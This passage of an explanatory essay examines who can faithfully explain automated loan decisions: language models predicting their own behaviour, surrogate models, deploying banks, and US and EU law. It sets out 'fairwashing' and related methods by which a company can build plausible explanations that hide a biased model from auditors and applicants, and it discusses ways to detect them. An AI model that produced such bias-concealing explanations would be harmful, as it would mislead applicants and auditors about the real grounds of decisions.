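Karvonen and colleagues ran Binder's test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number of claims about the other. Each claim was that a particular edit to a prompt, such as renaming "max" and "min", would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

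The researchers then tested the models on new claims, 1,497 about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself. All four trained models came close to Opus 4.8 or matched it, although Opus had no training on either Qwen or Llama.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. They asked models how likely an edit was to change an answer, and Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. An advantage did appear when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

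Even strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem, and GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts. When asked separately, it predicted that the statement would not change its answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. In the hint task, the explainer has to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. Qwen can do this by answering the question, while Llama has to guess which questions Qwen gets wrong. Karvonen and colleagues test claims about how often something happens across many answers to many kinds of prompts, so Qwen can't check them by answering once.

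If this is the reason, the hint task shows that a model can repeat its own decision, which is useful for prediction but isn't the same as reporting reasons. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the related point that Binder's original result is consistent with a model simulating its own computation. Moreno could likewise predict her vote on a signed notice by deciding that case, without knowing why she voted as she did in this one.

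In the tasks about features and activations, a copy of the decider has a different advantage as the explainer. The explainer receives numbers from inside the decider, and a copy can read them in its own format, which very likely helps. But a person who has been refused a loan doesn't need to know what a pattern of activation responds to, so we can learn little from these tasks about the explanations that person needs.

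Some of the disagreement remains. Karvonen and colleagues report that Binder's group found no advantage when it used hints, though with a different pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more training to show it on a wide range of prompts than on a narrow task. Training the same pair of models on both tasks, with the same number of examples, would help decide between these explanations.

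How useful an explanation is also depends on the kind of decision. In Mayne and colleagues' study, most of the questions had a fixed set of features and a yes-or-no answer, so an explanation could be useful just by naming the decisive feature. Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar test to unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations and found that the models' own explanations did not help predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Loan decisions are more like the questions in Mayne and colleagues' study.

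Some newer evidence for privileged access comes from an experiment in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), where training a model to explain itself also changed how it behaved. The training data described only the old behaviour, but the model's explanations came to fit its new behaviour better. A model that had only memorised the data could not have done this.

Singh and colleagues caution that simple classifiers, which saw only the input text, matched the models in some earlier experiments that seemed to show self-knowledge. In those experiments, the models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A good score for self-explanation is therefore weak evidence of privileged access until a test shows that an outsider with the same information does worse.

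### Explainers that hide a bias

The explainers described so far can be wrong, but nobody designed them to mislead. A company worried about an audit could instead search for an explanation that makes a biased model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues named this "fairwashing" in 2019 and showed that it takes only a small change to the surrogate's objective:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

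Unfairness is the difference in how often the surrogate gives two groups the favourable result. The company sets β between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on looking fair. The method produces many rule lists, and the company can choose whichever suits it.

The researchers tried this on a model that used census data from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the original model and the least important in the rule list. The method worked less well on data about reoffending. The best list halved a gap of 17 points but agreed with the model on only 74.8 per cent of cases, so a careful auditor might reject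 it.

Misleading one person is easier than misleading an auditor, because the surrogate has to match only one decision. For every rejected woman in the census test, the method with β at 0.9 found a rule list that gave her the same result as the model and showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that misleading explanations could lead experts in the relevant field to trust a problematic model.

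*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that testing a fairwashed surrogate on new people is not a good way to catch it, even though the company designed it for those who complained. The surrogates in the study agreed with the decider about as often on new people as on the original group. They also continued to fit when the researchers replaced the decider with a different model.

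In three of the follow-up study's four datasets, surrogates with less than half of the decider's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 90 per cent of cases. In the fourth, on reoffending, they agreed on more than 81 per cent. The result for credit card default means less, because approval rates there differed by only 2 or 3 points between the sexes. The census result is more worrying, because the gap was 16 or 17 points and the surrogates hid at least half of it while agreeing with the decider on more than 92 per cent of cases.

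A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* points out that several changes may each be enough to reverse a decision, so whoever provides the explanation can choose among them. For example, if a loan model weighs both savings and address, the bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another $5,000 in savings would have been enough, without mentioning that a different address would have been too. The paper also concludes that, in general, nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely.

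An auditor who can run the decider has a much better chance of finding what a decision depended on than one who sees only the surrogate. She can change the postcode on Nadia's form and see the refusal change to an approval, which Nadia can't do without access to the decider.

### Whether a model can adopt an explanation

Moreno adopts her clerk's draft if she understands it, could have rejected it and will answer for it. An ordinary loan model doesn't meet the first condition, because it takes in numbers and can't read a sentence. Another model's explanation of its decision might be accurate, but it can't become the loan model's own statement of reasons the way a clerk's draft can become a judge's.

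A language model can at least process the text. The bank could show it the explainer's draft and ask whether it agrees. But agreement is informative only if the model would have disagreed with a wrong explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes when Karvonen and colleagues asked whether its answer would have changed without the user's opinion. A much larger Qwen model always said no. Because each model gave the same answer every time, neither answer can be used to determine whether the opinion mattered in a particular case.

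Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B. Its answer was then yes in 82 per cent of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of cases where it hadn't. A bank could therefore use a trained model to screen out some bad explanations. This would still only check accuracy, which an outside model might do equally well, and it wouldn't make the explanation any more the decider's own.

The decider could reject an explanation the way a judge can only if it also had the power to change the result. The bank could give the model that power by returning the case with the draft explanation and letting it decide again. If the draft gave low income as the reason for denial and the model found the income high enough, it might approve the loan. The bank would have to test whether the model responded to bad drafts, for example by planting some. None of the experiments described here gave the decider this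 opportunity.

Making the decider answer for the explanation is even harder. Moreno's opinion about the missing signature commits her court in later cases, and if she ignores it, a lawyer can quote it. A loan model that refused Nadia because of her postcode will refuse her for the same reason tomorrow, whatever the explanation said. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model to behave as its explanations say it does, even if the explanations were inaccurate when the model gave them. The explanation would then work a little like a precedent. They did not test this proposal.

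### How far the comparison with a clerk goes

Like a clerk who knows only the result of a case, a surrogate or an outside language model may produce a plausible explanation that fits this decision and many others but is not the actual reason for this one.

But the clerk's ground can still justify the result, because the statute does require a signature. An explanation of a loan model usually lacks this independent support. If the bank tells Nadia that it doesn't lend to people who earn less than $40,000, she can point to 25 people in other postcodes who earn less and got loans. The income rule is not the bank's policy, so it can't justify the refusal either.

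A clerk may also find it impossible to write an opinion that justifies the judge's vote, and a surrogate can provide a similar warning. When the best short rule list agrees with the model on only three-quarters of cases, the analyst has reason to doubt that any simple account of the model is true. Moreno could change her vote in response to her clerk's difficulty, but the loan model won't change anything, so the warning is useful only if someone at the bank acts on it.

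One advantage a second model has over a clerk is that it can rerun the decider with one fact changed, as often as necessary. Nobody can make Moreno forget the eviction case and decide it again as if the notice had been on time. So we can often find out what influenced a model even though its own explanations are unreliable, while with a judge we mostly have to rely on what she says.

Unlike a court, the bank can switch off the loan model and use the income rule to make its decisions if it thinks the rule is a good explanation. The explanation would then be faithful, because the rule would produce the result. Fifty of the 1,000 applicants would get a different answer, including 25 in the eight postcodes who would now get their loans. If the bank objects to those changes, it should not tell Nadia that her income was the reason.

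## Explanations written by the organisation that uses the AI

When a bank refuses a loan, it usually gives the applicant its reasons in a letter. The bank is the deploying organisation, meaning the company or public body that uses an AI system to make decisions about people. Its staff explain the decision, even if none of them has looked at the application. They also work for the company the applicant may want to complain about, whereas Judge Moreno's clerk has no stake in whether the landlord or the tenant wins.

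### From the score to the letter

Suppose Marta applies online for a loan of $5,000. The bank's scoring system gives her points on five factors, which add up to 170. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 200. Another program selects reasons from a fixed list and inserts them into a template for the refusal letter. The bank sends the letter in the name of the head of lending, who has never heard of Marta. If she phones to complain, an employee can probably see her score, the pass mark and the reasons listed in the letter.

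Before Marta applied, people at the bank had chosen the factors, the points, the pass mark, the method for selecting reasons and the wording of the letter, so nobody wrote an explanation specifically for her.

With a scoring system this simple, an employee could also look up how many points Marta got on each factor. If the score came from a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of facts, there would be no table of points to look up, and the staff would see only the score and whatever reasons an explaining program had attached to it.

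Some refusals also involve a person. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance on American refusal letters, ties the reasons to the stage at which the applicant failed. If Marta fails the scoring, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes and a loan officer then turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer refuses her after looking at her file, the letter must include reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

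### How the comparison changes the reasons

Marta lost points on all five factors, and the bank wants to list only the two that mattered most. A simple method is to rank the factors by how many points she lost compared with the best possible score. More generally, if sⱼ is her score on factor j and rⱼ is a reference score, the bank calculates

gapⱼ = rⱼ − sⱼ

and lists the factors with the largest gaps. The reference doesn't have to be the best possible score. The CFPB's guidance names two others, the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and the average among all applicants. The table shows each reference score, with Marta's gap in brackets.

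| Factor | Marta | Best possible | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 75 | 100 (25) | 76 (1) | 85 (10) |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 90 (60) | 34 (4) | 48 (18) |
| Share of credit limits in use | 35 | 70 (35) | 45 (10) | 50 (15) |
| Time in current job | 20 | 60 (40) | 26 (6) | 30 (10) |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 30 (20) | 22 (12) | 24 (14) |
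| Total | 170 | 350 (180) | 203 (33) | 237 (67) |

Compared with the best possible score, Marta's main problems are her short credit history and short time in her job. Compared with people who only just passed, they are her recent applications and how much of her available credit she uses. Compared with the average of all applicants, they are her credit history and how much of her available credit she uses.

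The score is 170 in every column, and each list is correct for its reference. The lists differ because some factors carry many points that hardly anyone earns. People who narrowly passed also lost 56 of the 90 points for credit history, so that factor barely distinguishes Marta from people who got a loan.

The choice affects what Marta does next. She is 30 points short, and she could gain up to 35 by paying down her credit cards. But if the letter cited her credit history and her job, she would likely conclude that she can only wait a few years. Listing four reasons instead of two would not fully solve the problem, because if the reference is the best possible score, the one factor left out would be her recent applications, where she differs most from people who just passed.

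An American bank probably couldn't use the best possible score in this case, because the CFPB accepts other methods only if they give results substantially similar to those of one of the two averages. But the CFPB accepts both averages, so the bank could lawfully send Marta either of two letters that share only one reason.

Explanations of machine-learning models have the same problem. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. If the system only adds up points, a common version of SHAP gives exactly the difference between the applicant's points for each feature and the group's average. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a toy dataset of two groups of people. When the reference group for one person was everybody instead of her own group, SHAP attributed the decision almost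 entirely to a different feature, although the model and the decision were the same.

### What an American bank has to tell her

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to the text reprinted by BankersOnline, the bank can't just tell Marta that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that it followed its internal standards.

The CFPB adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The bank doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against Marta. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so it might mention recent applications for credit in her letter without telling her how many are too many.

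The bank has to give the real factor even if the applicant won't understand how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". Suppose a bank refuses someone because of the age of his car and then notices that his income was too low anyway. The bank can't give income as the reason in the letter if the scoring system didn't count it, even though income would be a more respectable reason.

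A refusal letter has to give the actual reason for the result, whether or not it was a good one. Moreno's opinion would fail this test because it leaves out the late notice that decided her vote.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the European Union, the duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When such a decision is allowed, for instance because it is necessary for a contract, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

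Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and in 2022 Bordt and colleagues still expected that the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide. The court did so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, based on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the company Dun & Bradstreet.

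Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the actual assessment had led the phone company to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK could tell something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the result. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a plausible reason for a bad score, such as her age or address, she would have had no grounds to doubt it.

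An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need the data about her, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data count the same. To let her check the answer, the expert said, Dun & Bradstreet should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't easily understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For Marta, that could mean a letter stating that she would have got the loan if she had been using less than a fifth of her credit limits.

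If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and the court held that this was not allowed. It left the outcome of CK's own case to the Austrian courts (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

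The words "actually applied" make an invented explanation unlawful, even if it is clear and plausible. But CK may not be able to tell when an explanation is invented. The expert's list of scores concerns other people, so a judge might look at it on her behalf without showing it to her.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover every case in which a person makes the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. It covers decisions that a deploying organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. That would include a loan officer's decision made after reading a credit score. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

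The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first whenever its own right to an explanation applies (*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had come into force a few days earlier. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it among the postponed parts. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment does not change the dates of obligations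 it doesn't specifically address.

Article 86 seems to apply already, but the legal definition of the systems it covers does not apply yet. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system until December 2027. An applicant could answer that the act already lists such systems and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Until a court decides, applicants whose refusal was fully automated are safer relying on the GDPR.

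BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. It thinks organisations should explain these decisions without waiting for a request, and that an explanation should contain enough information for someone to recognise a violation and complain to a regulator. That would help people like CK, whose explanation visibly contradicted the result, more than people who receive a false explanation that looks true.

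### Why Marta can't check the letter

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a person who receives such an explanation to a man turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer rejects people because of their skin colour, but tells the man the reason is his white shoes. The man can see that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but he can't check whether the bouncer turns away everyone with white shoes.

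A company can do the same with a model. Divide the facts about an applicant into the ones the company is willing to mention, a, and the ones it wants to hide, h. The real model C uses both and produces the decision

y = C(a, h)

The company then builds another model, C′, which uses only the facts it is willing to mention and gives this applicant the same result:

C′(a) = y

The company sends the applicant the real decision with an explanation of C′. Like a fairwashed surrogate aimed at one person, C′ has to match only one decision, so the company can always find a model that does. For yes-or-no decisions, exactly half of the possible models that use only the acceptable facts will match. If the applicant checks the explanation against her own case, it will fit.

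To expose the trick, someone has to find two people who are the same in every acceptable respect but get different decisions, such as two men in white shoes of whom only one gets in. Le Merrer and Trédan used the records of 1,000 German bank customers to test how hard this is. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict which customers were bad credit risks, and treated four kinds of information as the ones to hide: employment, age, sex and marital status, and being a foreigner. When they replaced all four in one customer's record with another customer's, the prediction changed in 4.25 per cent of cases.

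If every pair has that chance of exposing the model, the chance that n pairs all fail to do so is

(1 − 0.0425)ⁿ

which falls below 1 per cent at 107 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan give a somewhat higher figure of 160. For sex and marital status alone, where only 0.27 per cent of replacements changed the prediction, they give 2,555. Even then, finding nothing would not clear the company, since its model might discriminate more rarely than the tester assumed.

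Marta can't run even one such test, because she can't apply again as a man or as a 60-year-old. If she kept applying as herself, she would lose more points for recent applications. Applicants could pool their letters, but they would need to find pairs with nearly identical finances.

She can check one kind of statement, though. If the bank tells her that lower card balances would have got her the loan, she can pay them down and reapply, as Nadia did with a higher income. That is a good reason to prefer the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, although she wouldn't learn from it that a different age would also have been enough.

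Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this" button to its advertisements. A study by Andreou and colleagues, which Le Merrer and Trédan cite, found that the button's explanations were incomplete and could be misleading. This doesn't show that Facebook was hiding anything, but its users had no way to tell what was missing.

### An explainer who may face a complaint

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between explanations that help both sides and explanations between opponents. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand the software's mistakes, because both want it to work. The bank knows that Marta may use its letter to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give her reasons that she can't contest.

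An organisation can usually avoid giving awkward reasons for an AI's decision without lying. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than a hundred different changes for each person that would have reversed the decision. In another test, they applied four explanation methods to the same decision and got markedly different answers. They also trained two models that agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, and found that the explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same. A bank can therefore choose, before anyone applies, a model and a method that seldom produce awkward reasons.

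They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This is convincing as a claim about which reasons come first, and Marta's table shows the same thing for a much simpler system. But some explanations are still false. The system gave Marta 10 points for recent applications and didn't use her address, so a letter citing her address would be false. The law can forbid false letters. To stop banks from choosing among the accurate ones, regulators would have to prescribe a reference point. Any choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but every bank would have to use the same one.

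Bordt and colleagues advise that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, because no bank will choose an explanation that reveals it. The bank's letters can still be useful to her because they contain claims she can test. If the bank told 500 people that it refused them because of their recent applications, she can rerun their cases with fewer recent applications and count how many would pass.

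Marta can't check an interested party's draft the way Bessemer City did in the Anderson case, because she doesn't know the points, the averages or the other applicants.

### Reasons for the policy and causes of the score

The bank's managers use a scoring system because it is cheaper and more consistent than asking loan officers to read every file. They count recent applications because past borrowers who had applied to many lenders repaid less often, and they set the pass mark at 200 because loans below it lost money. They understood these reasons, could have chosen differently and will have to defend the choice to a regulator. These are the bank's own reasons by the standard that applies to a judge and her clerk's draft.

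An employee can't give the cause of Marta's score as her own reason in this way, because she never thought about Marta's applications and concluded that Marta was a bad risk. The employee can report that Marta got 10 points for recent applications, as she could read out a thermometer.

For Marta's bank, the report and the justification are closely connected, because the managers approved the table that gives 10 points to someone with five recent applications. The bank could write in a letter that the system deducted points for these applications and that the bank counts them because such borrowers default more often. The report would then come with a justification that somebody at the bank had considered.

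If the bank used a model with hundreds of features, nobody would have approved a rule about Marta's particular combination of facts. The managers could still honestly explain why they relied on the model as a whole, perhaps because it predicted defaults better than the old system. But that reason would be the same for every applicant, so it wouldn't explain why Marta was refused. To explain her refusal, the staff would have to pass on an explaining program's output without being able to judge whether it was right.

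American law makes this difference awkward for a loan officer who sees a score of 170 on the screen and refuses the loan. Her honest reason is that the score was below 200, which is not specific enough under Regulation B. So the letter has to give the causes of the score, which she knows only from the system. This is better for Marta, who couldn't act on being told only that her score was too low. But the officer's signature doesn't show that she agrees with the reasons in the letter.

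Bordt and colleagues quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that data protection law requires a justification of automated decisions, not an account of how the system works. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a justification alone can't be enough, because a company could have good reasons for using credit scores and still send CK an explanation that didn't match her score.

A real review can turn a reported cause into the reviewer's own reason. Suppose Marta asks for a person to review her case, and the reviewer learns that all five applications were for the same loan, because Marta was comparing interest rates. The reviewer can approve the loan. If she refuses it because she thinks Marta is borrowing too much, she can explain that reason as her own. But she needs the time and authority to overrule the score. A reviewer with two minutes per case, whose manager questions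 every approval, is in much the same position as a judge who receives a draft the night before it is due.

### Whether the organisation is the decider

The scoring system gave Marta a score of 170, but the bank had decided that 170 means no loan, and it could have lent her the money anyway. The AI Act accordingly describes such a decision as one "taken by the deployer", and the American rules put the duty to give reasons on the creditor. That seems right, because a model's scores lead to refusals only if the bank acts on them, and the bank can stop doing so at any time.

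Who made the decision is less obvious when another company supplies the score. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The rating agency then counts as a decider even though it did not refuse the applicant itself. An American sample letter, which CustomsMobile reproduces, tells the applicant that the credit reporting agency "played no part in our decision", but an optional paragraph adds that the lender used a credit score from the same agency in making that decision.

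The European approach puts a duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was calculated. The American approach keeps the duty on the company that refused, which can't avoid it by referring the applicant to the agency. According to the CFPB, a lender that lists the main factors behind a credit score still hasn't given its own specific reasons for refusing. CK needed answers from both the phone company, which knew how it had used the score, and Dun & Bradstreet, which knew how it had calculated the score.

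If the bank is the decider, the model resembles a clerk whose recommendation the judge has promised to follow in every case. Moreno could not promise that, because her job is to consider each case herself. Nobody expects a bank to deliberate over every $5,000 loan, so it can reasonably set a policy once and apply it to thousands of people.

This gives the bank's explanation one advantage over Moreno's opinion. Before Marta applied, the managers already had their reasons for counting recent applications, so those reasons could influence the result, unlike the missing signature in Moreno's case. It also means the bank can't blame the algorithm for a bad reason.

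But a judge can change the result when she reads her clerk's draft, while nobody at the bank checks Marta's letter against her file. The clerk might also tell the judge that he can't defend the outcome. A template produces a letter even when the reasons are bad, so an employee has to look for bad reasons deliberately, for example by pulling a hundred refusals a month and asking whether she would defend each letter to the person who received it. She might discover that the system counts five quotes for one loan as five applications. The bank could then correct Marta's score and change the rule for later applicants.
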